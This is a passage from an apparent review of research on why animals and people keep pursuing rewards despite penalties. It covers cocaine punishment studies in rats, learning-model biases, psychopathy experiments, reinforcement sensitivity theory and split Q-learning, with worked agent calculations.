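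In the second procedure, a rat presses a "seeking" lever until a "taking" lever appears, then presses the taking lever once to receive the drug. Pelloux, Murray and Everitt (2014), in *Differential vulnerability to the punishment of cocaine related behaviours*, gave a shock in place of the reward on a random half of these cycles. Rats working for sucrose cut back much more than rats working for cocaine. The cocaine rats gave up punished taking more readily when they could also get sucrose by poking their noses into a hole. After longer cocaine use, the sucrose helped them give up punished seeking as well, but some rats continued regardless.

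In that experiment, a shocked cycle brought no cocaine, so the rats could learn from the missing reward as well as the shock. Jones, Paladino and colleagues (2023) came closer to the button example in *Punishment resistance for cocaine is associated with inflexible habits in rats*. They shocked 54 rats on a third of trials, just after the rats finished with the seeking lever, and the taking lever then appeared as usual. On the fourth day, the average rat still completed a little over half its normal number of trials. Jones and colleagues classed rats that completed at least 65% as punishment resistant.

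They also tested for habit, before and after the four days of shocks, by giving each rat a dose of cocaine and then letting it press the seeking lever. A goal-directed rat, which presses in order to get cocaine, should press less when it has just had some, while a habitual rat should press as usual. If habit caused the resistance, the first test should have predicted which rats would resist, but it did not. In the second test, rats that had persisted more under punishment tended to be more habitual, with correlations of 0.35 in males (not quite significant) and 0.43 in females. Among the males, both resistant and sensitive rats had been habitual at the start, and only the sensitive ones became goal-directed. Punishment seems to break the habit in most rats, but it may fail to do so in resistant ones.

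Some resistant rats pressed less after a dose of cocaine even in the second test. They were still working for the drug, so habit can't be the whole explanation. These rats would fit a rival theory, mentioned by Jones and colleagues, that addicted animals pursue the drug deliberately because they overvalue it.

The pattern was similar in rats that worked for food. On the fourth day of shocks, males still earned pellets at 79% of their usual rate, while males working for cocaine completed 58% of their usual trials. The two figures measure slightly different things and the food rats were on a restricted diet, but they suggest that a rat can resist punishment without having taken a drug. In *Random interval schedule of reinforcement influences punishment resistance for cocaine in rats*, Jones, Spencer and colleagues (2024) compared seeking levers that required a number of presses with levers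 that required an amount of time to pass, and found that the schedule influenced resistance for cocaine. When the reward depends on time, a single press makes little difference to it, which encourages habits but could also make it harder to notice what a press causes.

Other researchers look for weakened control in the brain. *Neurobehavioral Precursors* examines the circuits between the frontal lobes and the striatum. *Incentive Cocaine‐Seeking Habits and Their Compulsive Manifestation* links both the habit and its persistence under shock to a loss of dopamine transporters in the striatum's astrocytes, a type of support cell. Changes like these could accompany a strong habit, an overvalued drug or a failure to stop, so finding them does not show which of these keeps the rat pressing.

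When Jones and colleagues turned off the shocks, the rats recovered their usual level of responding before the second test, so punishment had suppressed the behaviour only temporarily. Animals that still complete half of their trials should recover quickly because they soon find out that the shocks have stopped. The button-presser would take longer because, once it values pressing at −1, it presses on only 5% of trials and needs about 20 trials on average just to discover that the penalty has gone.

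### Not knowing or not minding

Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues suggest, in the rat paper, that drugs may promote resistance to punishment by making it harder for an animal to detect what causes it. If so, the two lines of research would have the same explanation. This is hard to believe in some cases because of how the cocaine tests work. *Sign- and goal-tracking score does not correlate with addiction-like behavior* describes a procedure in which a rat pokes its nose into a hole five times for each dose. The first poke turns on a green light that signals shock, the fourth brings a shock, and the fifth brings the cocaine together with another shock. A rat that keeps taking cocaine has therefore had ample opportunity to learn what causes the shocks.

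In the two-lever task, by contrast, the shocks were rare and delayed, and the rat could confuse the two levers. The researchers think the sparse schedule probably raised the number of insensitive rats. Each group has therefore used a task that favours its own explanation. Animals that persist when shocks are rare and hard to trace mostly don't know that their response causes them, whereas animals that persist when every response is shocked mostly know this and continue.

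The effect of drug history also counts against ignorance as the main cause of persistence in the cocaine experiments. Rats with a brief history all stopped seeking the drug, so the connection between seeking and punishment was not hard to learn. Ignorance could still explain the persistence if long exposure damaged the ability to learn that connection, but these experiments did not measure that ability. In people, there is strong evidence that ignorance explains persistence when penalties are rare, because giving them the missing knowledge changed their behaviour.

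Several tests could distinguish the causes in a single subject. The table gives what each cause predicts for a subject that persists.

| Test | Doesn't know the cause | Undervalues the penalty | Acts out of habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain or clearly signal what causes the penalty | Stops | Continues | Mostly continues |
| Make the penalty larger but no more frequent | May slow down generally | Stops at a certain size | Stops if the habit is weak enough |
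| Satisfy the appetite for the reward first | Responds less | Responds less | Responds as before |
| Allow one choice per trial between the punished option and a safe one with the same reward | No preference | Prefers the safe option | Slow to move to the safe option |

The last test best separates agents that don't know which option is punished from agents that give the penalty too little weight. In the lever and planet tasks, each option was rewarded independently, so avoiding the punished one meant losing its reward. If the subject can choose only one option on each trial and both bring the same reward, the rewards cancel out. An agent that counts a 2-point penalty at a quarter of its size then values the safe option half a point more and, with a β of 3, chooses it 82% of the time. An agent that doesn't know which option is punished chooses each about equally often.

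The experimenter could then measure the weight by gradually reducing the safe option's reward. If the punished option gave 1 point, the agent with a weight of a quarter would switch back to it once the safe option gave less than half a point. An agent that counted the penalty in full would stay with the safe option even if it gave nothing. None of these experiments has used this method with subjects who were shown to know what caused the penalty.

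## Differences between people in learning from reward and punishment

Most people learn something from a penalty, but ordinary volunteers react strongly to losses in some experiments and nearly ignore them in others. There is weaker evidence than commonly thought for psychologists' long-held suspicion that people with psychopathy, a condition marked by superficial charm, lack of empathy and impulsive behaviour, respond to rewards but not to penalties.

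### Reactions to a single gain or loss

*Reward and punishment act as distinct factors in guiding behavior* (Kubanek, Snyder and Abrams, 2015) measured how a single gain or loss changes the next choice. Students heard clicks in both ears, or saw flashes on both sides of a screen, and had to say which side had more. The numbers were often so close that the students were unsure. After each answer, a token worth between 5 and 25 cents appeared, and the student won that amount if correct or lost it if wrong. The outcome of one trial gave no information about the next, so an ideal player would have ignored it.

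After a win, the 88 students tended to give the same answer again, and the larger the win, the stronger this tendency was. After a loss, they tended to switch answers, about equally whether they had lost 5 cents or 25. *Carrot or stick?*, Washington University in St. Louis' account of the study, reports that losses had two to three times the impact of gains.

An outcome weight can't produce this pattern, because any weight above zero makes a 25-cent loss count five times as much as a 5-cent one. Suppose the button-pressing agent instead registers every loss as 1.5 points, whatever its size. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2, a press registers as −0.5 and the agent stops. If both amounts are ten times larger, a press registers as 10 − 1.5 = +8.5, and the agent continues despite a net loss of 10 points each time. Raising the penalty further would not change its behaviour.

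In the pirate game, Jean-Richard-dit-Bressel and colleagues found that frequent small attacks deterred players more than rare large ones with the same average loss. Reacting roughly the same way to every loss, whatever its size, would also help to explain this result, since the small attacks were four times as frequent.

People do take the size of a penalty into account when they know it beforehand. In *Dissociable influences of reward and punishment on adaptive cognitive control*, participants who expected a larger punishment for each error worked more slowly and more accurately. Kubanek and colleagues' finding that people react the same way to small and large losses may therefore be limited to unexpected losses, or to choices where there is nothing to plan.

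### Losses that people ignore or forget

The mushroom experiment by Huys and colleagues seems to show the opposite. In the version with uncertain outcomes, the correct response to a mushroom won 20 cents 70% of the time and lost 20 cents otherwise. The odds were reversed for the wrong response, so losses were as informative as gains. Yet the average weight volunteers gave to losses was not significantly different from zero, and all 46 gave more weight to gains than to losses. Further analyses ruled out a general tendency to repeat choices as the explanation.

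It is hard to believe that these volunteers would keep pressing a rewarded button however large the penalty, as a weight of zero literally implies. In another part of the experiment, they almost always chose correctly between pictures that had come with gains and pictures that had come with losses, so they had noticed the losses. Ignoring losses also did little harm to their choices in the mushroom task. A loss that counted as zero would still disappoint someone who expected to win, and each mushroom allowed only two responses, so the gains were enough to identify the better one.

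Huys and colleagues suggest that people might rely on gains because a reward identifies an action to take, while a punishment only rules one out. If one button in ten pays, a single win identifies it, but a loss on one button leaves nine to try.

They also expected losses to matter more in tasks where the best possible result is to avoid losing. Palminteri, Khamassi and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual modulation of value signals in reward and punishment learning*, propose a mechanism for this, in which people learn the value of an option relative to its context. Where the usual result is a loss of half a point, losing nothing counts as a gain of half a point, so people can learn to avoid losses in the same way they learn to seek gains. If so, an estimate of how much someone weighs losses in one task may not reliably predict their behaviour in another.

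Memory may explain part of the disagreement between the two experiments. The students judging clicks chose again immediately after a loss, whereas the volunteers sorting mushrooms usually saw other mushrooms before seeing the same one again. Hitchcock, Kim and Frank (2025), in *How Working Memory and Reinforcement Learning Interact When Avoiding Punishment*, tested 275 people on a task where this kind of delay matters. For each image, one key always won, another did nothing and a third always lost. Participants learned between one and five images at a time and later took two surprise tests without feedback.

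Participants avoided the losing keys during learning but had forgotten much of this by the tests. In the model Hitchcock and colleagues fitted, people avoided punishment mainly by using working memory, which is fast but soon fades, while the slower trial-and-error system retained little about punishment. Someone who learned this way would stop pressing a penalised button while the losses were fresh, then start again after a break even though the penalty still applied. A low weight on penalties, a low learning rate or a habit would not predict this relapse.

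Hitchcock and colleagues expected people with symptoms of depression or anxiety to avoid losses more during learning and to remember less about them later. They deliberately recruited many such people, but the symptoms made little difference to performance. This is a little surprising, because an earlier meta-analysis by Pike and Robinson found higher learning rates for punishment in depression and anxiety.

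### Positivity bias or a habit of repeating choices

Many experiments have found a positivity bias in volunteers. The main objection is that researchers can mistake a choice trace for this bias when their model leaves out the trace.

Suppose an agent starts with a value of zero for each of two options, learns from gains and losses at the same rate of 0.2, and has a β of 3. After its first choice, it has a 65% chance of picking the same option again if it won 1 point, and a 35% chance if it lost 1 point. Adding a choice trace with a strength of 0.4, which favours the last option chosen, raises these chances to 73% and 45%.

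A researcher whose model has no trace must explain both numbers by learning alone. The best-fitting learning rate is then 0.33 for the win and 0.07 for the loss. The agent appears to learn about five times faster from gains than from losses, although it actually learns at the same rate from both.

The obvious remedy is to fit a model that includes both repetition and biased learning. When Sugawara and Katahira fitted one to data from their own online experiment, the bias disappeared but the repetition remained. They also reanalysed two older datasets in which other researchers had reported a bias, and it remained in only one. Palminteri (2023), in *Choice-confirmation bias and gradual perseveration in human reinforcement learning*, fitted such a model to data from nine experiments. Adding a choice trace made the bias significantly smaller, but it remained in the combined results.

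The positivity bias is probably real but smaller than estimates from models without a choice trace. The habit of repeating choices is also real. In a sequential decision task designed by Legler, Cuevas Rivera and colleagues (2025), how often someone had chosen an action influenced whether they chose it again. A learning rate that falls with experience can also be mistaken for a positivity bias, and needs a separate test.

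Differences between groups can remain after a model accounts for repetition. In *Impaired Learning From Negative Feedback in Stimulant Use Disorder*, the best model had separate learning rates for reward and punishment, and tendencies to repeat a location or a stimulus. People with stimulant use disorder had a punishment learning rate 0.055 lower than other participants (95% interval 0.004 to 0.103), but the groups did not differ in their tendencies to repeat. The interval almost reaches zero, but a second experiment found the same difference. People with the disorder also had lower reinforcement sensitivity, so slow learning from penalties was only part of their difficulty.

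### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

People can also keep avoiding something for too long. Sharp, Russek and colleagues (2022), in *Humans perseverate on punishment avoidance goals in multigoal reinforcement learning*, gave 192 people a game with two actions, each of which could lead to a gold circle, a black circle, both or neither. On some trials the goal was to seek reward, and only a gold circle affected the score, winning a point. On the others the goal was to avoid punishment, and only a black circle affected the score, losing a point. The circles' point values stayed on the screen while participants chose, and the goal changed often.

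On reward trials, many participants still avoided actions that tended to lead to a black circle, even though black circles were harmless then. They were less inclined to keep pursuing gold circles on punishment trials. Sharp and colleagues call this strategy goal perseveration. It spares people the effort of switching goals, but in simulations, a player who followed the current instruction earned about 40% more than one who always pursued both goals.

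Prasad's simulated agents stayed away from a safe route because they lacked information. That can't be the reason here, because on every trial the game showed participants what the other action would have led to.

Sharp and colleagues also compared two models. In the first, people differ in how strongly they pursue the two goals, and in the second, they learn about the two circles at different rates. The first fitted better (BIC 32,811 against 33,098). However, players simulated from their best model showed only a weak trend towards greater persistence for punishment, so the size of the asymmetry is uncertain. Participants who worried more in daily life tended to persist more in avoidance, though Sharp and colleagues describe this result as preliminary.

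This experiment is evidence against the idea that people simply care less about punishment. They may learn less from a loss than from a gain in the mushroom task and still find it harder to unlearn a danger.

### Why loss aversion does not contradict these results

Kahneman and Tversky found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. For example, most people refuse a coin toss that would win or lose them 10 dollars. This loss aversion can coexist with a positivity bias, because loss aversion concerns how much a known loss counts when someone decides, while a positivity bias concerns how far an experienced loss changes what they expect.

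One person can have both. Suppose someone counts losses at twice their size, and a button wins or loses 1 point with equal probability. If an experimenter describes these odds, the person values a press at half of +1 plus half of −2, or −0.5, and refuses. Now suppose the same person has to discover the odds by pressing, with learning rates of 0.5 for positive errors and 0.1 for negative ones. Using the earlier method, their estimate settles where the rises and falls cancel:

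0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − V) = 0.1 × 0.5 × (V + 2)

This gives a V of +0.5. The person counts every loss double and would refuse the gamble on paper, but would still keep pressing the button in practice.

The results of Huys and colleagues are harder to reconcile, because the researchers estimated a low weight on losses, not just a low learning rate. But they inferred that weight from how losses changed later choices, so a loss that someone disliked and then forgot would also produce a low estimate. In a described gamble, the possible loss is stated when the person chooses, so they don't have to remember it.

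### A card game that gets worse

Psychologists usually assess psychopathy with Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist. An interviewer scores twenty traits and behaviours, and a common cut-off for the diagnosis is 30 points. Most of the experiments compare prisoners who score high with prisoners who score low.

Newman, Patterson and Kosson (1987), in *Response perseveration in psychopaths*, gave prisoners a card game on a computer. On each turn the player could either play another card, which won or lost a small sum, or quit and keep the money. The chance of winning started at 90% and fell by ten percentage points after every ten cards, so the last ten of the hundred cards all lost. If each card wins or loses 1 point, an average player is 20 points ahead after 50 cards, back to zero after 90, and 10 points down after 100. The difficulty is noticing that the odds have become unfavourable after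 a good start.

In a computer card game, prisoners with psychopathy played more cards and lost more money than other prisoners. But the difference disappeared when the computer also showed players their running results and made them wait five seconds before the next decision.

The number of cards played is weak evidence of why someone keeps playing. An agent that counts losses at a quarter of their size breaks even when one card in five wins, which happens between cards 71 and 80. An agent that learns five times faster from good surprises breaks even when one card in six wins, so it should quit at almost the same point. Slow learning could delay both a little further. The wait is more informative, because it shouldn't change how much a loss counts or how fast someone learns from it. It could give the player time to take in the loss, or interrupt a habit of turning over cards. The display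 of running results weakens this test, since it would help any slow learner.

The card game doesn't test persistence in the strict sense, because its wins become rarer as its losses become more common, as in a reversal.

### The number game

Blair and colleagues (2004) devised the task described near the start, with its four winning and four losing numbers. The gains and losses were 1, 700, 1,400 and 2,000 points, and each number appeared ten times. Offenders with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than other offenders. The comparison group made fewer of these errors as the losses grew, but the group with psychopathy did not. The two groups performed alike on the winning numbers, and both missed fewer of those worth more points.

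The normal results on winning numbers rule out general carelessness. They also count against an overall tendency to press the button, which would have reduced omission errors and increased passive avoidance errors.

The flat response to the size of the loss is hard to interpret, because an agent that undervalues losses should still avoid large ones more than small ones. With 1,000 points as one unit and β = 3, an agent that has learned the outcomes and counts losses at a quarter of their size responds to the 700-point number on 37% of trials, the 1,400-point number on 26% and the 2,000-point number on 18%. An agent that learns slowly from losses should also show a decline. A flat response suggests that players noticed the loss but not its size, or that they missed it or forgot which number had caused it. The students in Kubanek's study, who had no psychopathy diagnosis, also reacted the same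 way to losses of different sizes.

De Brito and colleagues later ran the same task with 65 people in three groups: violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy, violent offenders with antisocial personality disorder but not psychopathy, and non-offenders. Both offender groups tended to make more passive avoidance errors, but the difference between the three groups just missed statistical significance (p = .06). The size of the loss made no significant difference in any group, so the most striking part of the original result did not replicate.

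The estimated effect of group was moderate, accounting for about 9% of the variation, and a larger sample might have confirmed it. But the offenders without psychopathy showed the same tendency, so it may have more to do with antisocial behaviour in general than with psychopathy. All groups made fewer errors as the game went on, and there was no sign that the offenders improved more slowly. The offenders were learning from losses, and the results don't suggest that they would have kept responding to losing numbers indefinitely.

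### Reversals, adolescents and fitted models

Budhani, Richell and Blair (2006), in *Impaired Reversal but Intact Acquisition*, found that people with psychopathy learned an initial rule normally but had trouble after it reversed. This fits the card game, where trouble also begins once a good option turns bad. But as the earlier analysis of reversals showed, we can't conclude from a slow reversal that someone undervalues penalties.

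Similar work with adolescents concerns conduct disorder, a diagnosis for severe and repeated antisocial behaviour in young people. Researchers pay special attention to those with callous-unemotional traits, such as reduced guilt and empathy. According to *Boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits*, behavioural studies have found that young people with conduct problems are drawn to large, immediate rewards and struggle to hold back a previously rewarded response as punishment increases. This difficulty is close to persistence in the strict sense, but it could reflect a strong attraction to reward as easily as weak learning from punishment.

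Zhang, Aloi and colleagues (2023), in *Dysfunction in differential reward-punishment responsiveness in conduct disorder*, scanned 101 adolescents with conduct disorder and 77 without it. The abnormality in the difference between their responses to reward and punishment was related to the severity of callous-unemotional traits but not to irritability. This difference score doesn't show which response is abnormal, because a weak response to reward can change it as much as a weak response to punishment.

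Fitted learning models can separate these possibilities in principle. *Action initiation and punishment learning differ from childhood to adolescence* fitted such models to data from 742 people aged 9 to 18, who played a game much like Blair's but with abstract objects instead of numbers. The models had separate terms for learning from reward, learning from punishment and a general readiness to respond. Punishment learning and readiness to respond changed between childhood and adolescence, while reward learning stayed stable. Comparisons of young people with and without conduct disorder therefore need groups of the same age.

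*The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* reviews several earlier models, including a simulation that reproduced the performance of offenders with psychopathy by weakening the links between stimuli and punishments. In a separate experiment, adolescents with conduct problems had weaker brain signals related to the values that a learning model assigned to their actions.

In the paper's own experiments, students with strong psychopathic traits performed as well as others, but their estimated learning rate for positive prediction errors was unexpectedly lower when they were trying to avoid losses. They seemed to learn less from avoiding a loss. This differs from learning too little when a loss occurs, and counting losses more sensitively would not correct it. Since the students' scores did not differ, the result depends on the model being right.

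### Three explanations for poor avoidance in psychopathy

The simplest explanation is that losses feel less bad to people with psychopathy, which corresponds to a low weight on penalties. They may instead feel losses as much as anyone but learn less from them, which corresponds to a low learning rate for bad outcomes. Other psychologists propose that the systems for avoidance or conflict are weak, an idea from a wider theory of personality.

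The response modulation hypothesis attributes the problem to attention. Gorenstein and Newman proposed its first version in 1980, after noticing a resemblance to animals with damage to the septum and hippocampus, two structures deep in the brain. These animals ignored punishment only when a reward was on offer. In later versions, people with psychopathy who are pursuing a goal fail to shift attention to anything outside it, so they miss losses they would otherwise take seriously.

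The three explanations predict different results.

| Test | Losses feel less bad | Losses are felt but teach less | Attention stays on the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding losses is the only goal | More errors than other people | More errors than other people | Normal |
| Forced pause after each outcome | Little change | Little change | Fewer errors |
| Bodily reaction to a loss | Weak | Normal | Weak during the pursuit of a reward, otherwise normal |
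| Gambles described in words, with nothing to learn | Accepts worse losses than other people | Normal | Normal |

*Passive Avoidance Learning in Psychopathic and Nonpsychopathic Offenders* tested the first prediction with 60 male prisoners. In one version of the task, prisoners won money for correct responses and lost it for incorrect ones. In the other, they could only lose money, either by responding to the wrong stimulus or by failing to respond to the right one. Prisoners with psychopathy made more passive avoidance errors than the others in the first version, but did as well as the others in the second.

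A low weight on losses doesn't predict this. With stakes of 1 point and a β of 3, an agent that counts losses at a quarter of their size responds to a losing stimulus on 32% of trials in either version, compared with 5% for an agent that counts them in full. The result favours the attention hypothesis, although 60 prisoners are too few to show that two groups perform equally well. Finding a significant group difference in only one version also doesn't prove that the size of the difference depends on the version.

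Physiological measurements have given the hypothesis less support. Arnett, Howland and colleagues (1993), in *Autonomic Responsivity During Passive Avoidance in Incarcerated Psychopaths*, predicted that prisoners with psychopathy would have faster heart rates after punishment than other prisoners, reasoning that they keep approaching a goal after punishment and that approach speeds up the heart. The prisoners with psychopathy instead had slower heart rates than the others. A weak reaction could mean that losses felt less bad to these prisoners, or that they barely noticed the losses.

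*The Response Modulation Hypothesis of Psychopathy* (Smith and Lilienfeld, 2015) combined 94 samples totalling 7,340 participants. People with more psychopathic traits had more difficulty adjusting a dominant response. The correlation was .20, equivalent to a difference between groups of 0.41 standard deviations, so psychopathy accounted for about 4% of the variation in this difficulty. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the psychopathic group would do worse than about 66% of the comparison group, which means the groups' scores overlap heavily.

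The effect appeared in emotionally neutral tasks as well as emotional ones, as the attention hypothesis predicts. It also varied with the task, the measure of psychopathy and the participants' anxiety. Two checks suggested publication bias, a tendency for positive results to be published more often, so the true effect may be smaller. Smith and Lilienfeld concluded that the hypothesis conflicts with several replicated findings and probably can't explain psychopathy as a whole. Its defenders replied that in the meta-analysis Smith and Lilienfeld had confused the hypothesis with the tasks used to test it and had misread some of its predictions.

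Evidence is also weak for the idea that losses feel less bad to people with psychopathy. *Parsing fear* (Hoppenbrouwers, Bulten and Brazil, 2016) separated the automatic processing of threats from the conscious experience of fear. Psychopathy correlated at .21 with impaired threat processing, but only at .097 with reduced fear, and the latter correlation was not statistically significant. People with psychopathy may therefore have more trouble registering a threat than feeling afraid of one. How far this applies to penalties in a card game is uncertain, because someone can dislike losing money without being afraid of it.

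## Reinforcement sensitivity theory and its use for artificial learners

The idea that people with psychopathy have a weak system for avoidance or conflict comes from reinforcement sensitivity theory, which the British psychologist Jeffrey Gray began to develop around 1970. The theory explains personality differences by how sensitive people's brains are to reward, threat and conflict. A few researchers have since used it to design artificial agents, or to argue about what could go wrong with them.

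### Gray's theory and the revision of 2000

Gray studied how anxiety-relieving drugs affect animals and proposed that they all weaken one brain system, which he called the behavioural inhibition system (BIS). In his original theory, this system responded to signals of punishment and to the absence of an expected reward by halting whatever the animal was doing. A behavioural approach system (BAS) responded to signals of reward and to the absence of an expected punishment. A third system produced fight or flight in response to punishment itself, such as the pain of a shock. Gray proposed that people with a sensitive BAS tend to be impulsive and that those with a sensitive BIS tend to be anxious.

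On this account, the reward for pressing a button drives the approach system and the penalty drives the inhibition system, so an agent with weak inhibition keeps pressing. In 1980 the psychologist Don Fowles proposed that weak inhibition is a key element of psychopathy.

Gray and Neil McNaughton reassigned the systems' roles in 2000. Pickering and Corr, in *J.A. Gray's Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory (RST) of Personality*, describe this as the theory's major revision. The approach system now handles all rewards. A fight-flight-freeze system (FFFS) handles all threats, learned or innate, and moves the animal away from them. The inhibition system, which previously detected punishment, now detects conflict between goals, most often when the same thing both attracts and repels the animal. It then halts the animal, raises its alertness and makes it gather information until one tendency prevails.

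A rat that smells a cat in an empty corner runs away, which Gray and McNaughton call fear. If the smell comes from the corner where the food is, the rat stops, stretches forward and sniffs, which they call anxiety. They separate the two partly because drugs that relieve anxiety reduce the hesitation but not the flight.

Since 2000, "a weak BIS" has meant a failure to stop and reassess rather than insensitivity to punishment, but many writers still use the older meaning.

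### Three routes to persistence

Corr and McNaughton (2012), in *Neuroscience and Approach/Avoidance Personality Traits*, describe approach and avoidance as tendencies that subtract from each other. The two sensitivities therefore act like the outcome weights on the button's reward and penalty. If both are normally 1, an agent persists despite the 2-point penalty when its approach sensitivity is 4 or when its avoidance sensitivity is a quarter. In both cases, only a penalty of more than 4 points stops it, so we can't tell from the button alone which sensitivity is unusual. But an agent with strong approach should also work unusually hard for rewards that carry no penalty, while one with weak avoidance should be slow to escape from a place that brings only penalties.

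A weak conflict system leads to persistence in a different way. Suppose that approach stays at 1 while avoidance starts at zero, and that each penalised press closes a tenth of the gap between avoidance and its final strength of 2. Avoidance then overtakes approach at the seventh press. If the agent also has a conflict system that halts it when the weaker of the two tendencies reaches 0.5, it stops after the third press and looks around, and may discover the new payoff. This rule is only an illustration, but it captures the idea that both tendencies have to be present. Without the conflict system, the agent would have pressed four more times.

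The delay could be much longer when the agent has to investigate before it can learn anything. Most players in the pirate game knew which ship attacked them but not which planet attracted it. A player who stopped to try one planet at a time might well have found out. The five-second wait in Newman's card game may have given players the pause that a conflict system would otherwise produce. Gray also located the inhibition system in the septum and hippocampus, and the effects of damage to these structures in animals inspired the attention hypothesis of psychopathy.

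The routes are not fully independent. At a sensitivity of 0.25, avoidance never quite reaches 0.5, so the agent doesn't hesitate either. An agent with strong approach stops after the third press, but it looks around and then resumes pressing.

| Test | Strong approach | Weak avoidance | Weak conflict system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work for a reward that carries no penalty | More than usual | Normal | Normal |
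| Escape from a threat with no reward nearby | Normal | Weak | Normal |
| Hesitation when reward and penalty coincide | Normal | Reduced | Reduced |
| Forced pause with clear information | Little change | Little change | Stops sooner |

The balance between approach and avoidance also depends on distance, because avoidance usually rises more steeply than approach as an animal nears its goal. Suppose that a rat d steps from some food has an approach strength of 6 − 0.5d and an avoidance strength of 9 − 1.5d. At six steps, approach is 3 and avoidance is 0, so the rat sets out. At three steps, both are 4.5 and it stops. A second rat with half the avoidance strength at every distance would reach the food. An experimenter who recorded only whether rats set out would see no difference between the two.

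Corr and McNaughton also separate how much an outcome is worth to someone from how strongly it moves them to act. They list five possible sources of individual differences: sensitivity to gains, sensitivity to losses, approach, avoidance and conflict. They treat loss aversion as part of how people value outcomes, so a person could weigh losses heavily and still have a weak tendency to avoid them. They recommend caution with the word "punishment" because it can refer to avoiding danger, approaching safety or holding back a response while approaching danger carefully, and these behaviours depend on different brain systems.

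An algorithm could make a similar distinction by weighting penalties separately when it learns and when it chooses. Suppose an agent stores a value of +1 for the reward and −2 for the penalty. If its choice weight on penalties drops to a quarter, it immediately prefers pressing. If only its learning weight drops to a quarter, the stored penalty first has to become smaller than the reward. That takes five presses at a learning rate of 0.2, and the agent rarely presses because it initially values pressing at −1.

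### How the theory has fared

Psychologists first tested the theory by assuming that sensitivity to reward and sensitivity to punishment had separate effects. Philip Corr proposed in his joint subsystems hypothesis that the reward and punishment systems also dampen each other, so a person's reaction to a penalty depends partly on how strongly reward attracts them. In experiments by Corr and colleagues, anxious people reacted more strongly to punishment cues, especially if they were also low in impulsivity. Separate effects may still appear when a task offers only rewards or only punishments.

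The joint hypothesis could explain why prisoners with psychopathy made extra passive avoidance errors when they could both win and lose money, but not when they could only lose it. With no reward on offer, nothing would dampen the avoidance system. However, the attention hypothesis predicts the same result. The joint hypothesis is also harder to refute, because almost any combination of results will fit it unless researchers specify in advance how strong the damping is.

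Measurement has been a bigger problem. Most studies use a questionnaire that Charles Carver and Teri White published in 1994. Dickison, Neo and colleagues (2026), in *A four-factor model of psychopathy assessed via neural reinforcement sensitivity theory*, point out that its inhibition scale has no items about inhibiting behaviour, while two fifths are about worry. The scale also shares 80% of its variance with a standard anxiety scale. A later version splits it into four anxiety items and three fear items, to match the revised theory. In 2012, Corr and McNaughton criticised researchers for often building such questionnaires on intuition and not checking them against brain activity or behaviour.

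Dickison and colleagues made that comparison. They advertised for people with features such as criminal convictions, impulsivity or a talent for conning others, recruited 250, and analysed data from 231. They used interviews and questionnaires to score each person on four parts of psychopathy: lack of feeling for others, manipulativeness, disinhibition and boldness.

The researchers then recorded electrical activity from the scalp during two tasks. In one, participants clicked left or right to match an arrow, but on a quarter of trials a tone told them not to click. The tone came early, late or at a medium delay, which the computer adjusted so that participants stopped about half the time. Going and stopping are evenly matched at the medium delay, so any extra brain rhythm there should reflect conflict between them. Activity after participants failed to stop served as the measure of the threat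 system. In the other task, participants picked one of two doors and won 50 cents or lost 25, which provided the measure of the approach system.

As expected, bolder people reported less fear, less anxiety and more approach on the questionnaires, and people with less feeling for others reported less anxiety. The brain measures did not show the expected correlations with psychopathy. Only one of the 16 correlations had a p-value below .05 (p = .02), and it did not survive correction for multiple tests. If the tests were independent, chance alone would produce at least one p-value below .05 56% of the time. An earlier study by the same group had found small associations, which this one did not reproduce.

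Dickison and colleagues then divided participants into thirds to look for non-linear relationships. The most disinhibited third had stronger conflict signals than the rest, the opposite of what Fowles's idea predicts. They also had stronger threat signals and weaker reward signals than the least disinhibited third. People with little feeling for others had weaker threat signals at one frequency and stronger ones at another. The researchers had not planned these analyses or preregistered the study. They attribute the earlier null results to non-linear relationships rather than low statistical power, but they also describe the study as probably underpowered.

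These results weaken the case for a faulty conflict system in psychopathy, but they provide little evidence about persistence. Neither task required participants to give up a rewarded response because of a new penalty, and the only penalty for a wrong click was a frowning face. Scalp electrodes also mainly pick up activity near the surface of the brain, while much of the theory concerns deeper structures. The researchers suggest that the theory may suit anxiety and related disorders better than psychopathy.

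### One signed number or two streams

Computer scientists have borrowed the idea of separate systems, although psychologists have not settled these questions. Fua, Horswill and colleagues (2009) argue in *Reinforcement Sensitivity Theory and Cognitive Architectures* that a single signed number loses information an agent needs. An option with no reward or penalty and an option with a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10 both total 0, but a person would be indifferent to the first and torn about the second.

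Suppose one option brings a reward of 10 and a penalty of 10, and another brings neither. An agent that knew both totals exactly would lose nothing by treating the options alike. But if its estimates of the reward and the penalty could each be off by 10%, the first option's total could lie anywhere between −2 and +2, so that option deserves a closer look. Storing the full range of totals the agent has experienced wouldn't reveal this uncertainty, because if the reward and the penalty always arrive together, every total is 0.

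Fua and colleagues were building a simplified version of the revised theory into animated characters for games and other interactive entertainment. They presented it as work in progress, so it is better read as a design proposal than as evidence about how such agents learn.

Later algorithms do keep reward and penalty apart while learning. In *A Story of Two Streams*, Lin, Cecchi and colleagues (2020) present split Q-learning, which has a positive and a negative value for every action. For a task with one step, such as the button, the updates are

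new positive value = λ⁺ × old positive value + a × (w⁺ × reward − old positive value)

new negative value = λ⁻ × old negative value + a × (w⁻ × penalty − old negative value)

Here the penalty is a negative number, a is the learning rate, and the w terms are outcome weights. The λ terms control memory. At 1 the agent keeps its old value, and below 1 it loses part of that value at every update. In tasks with several steps, each stream also adds its own estimate of what comes later. The agent chooses by the sum of the two streams' values.

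With every λ and w set to 1, the two updates add up to the ordinary delta rule, so splitting the value in two does not by itself change how the button-presser behaves, but it lets a designer give the streams different settings. A low w⁻ is the familiar low weight on penalties, while a low λ⁻ makes the agent forget past penalties. With a learning rate of 0.2 and a λ⁻ of 0.5, the negative value for a 2-point penalty settles at −0.57 instead of −2. The total is then +0.43, and with a β of 3 the agent presses on 78% of trials indefinitely, although it gives each penalty full weight when it arrives. At this learning rate, any λ⁻ below 0.8 leaves the agent preferring to press. When every press is penalised, forgetting penalties can therefore make persistence permanent, whereas slow learning only delays the change in preference.

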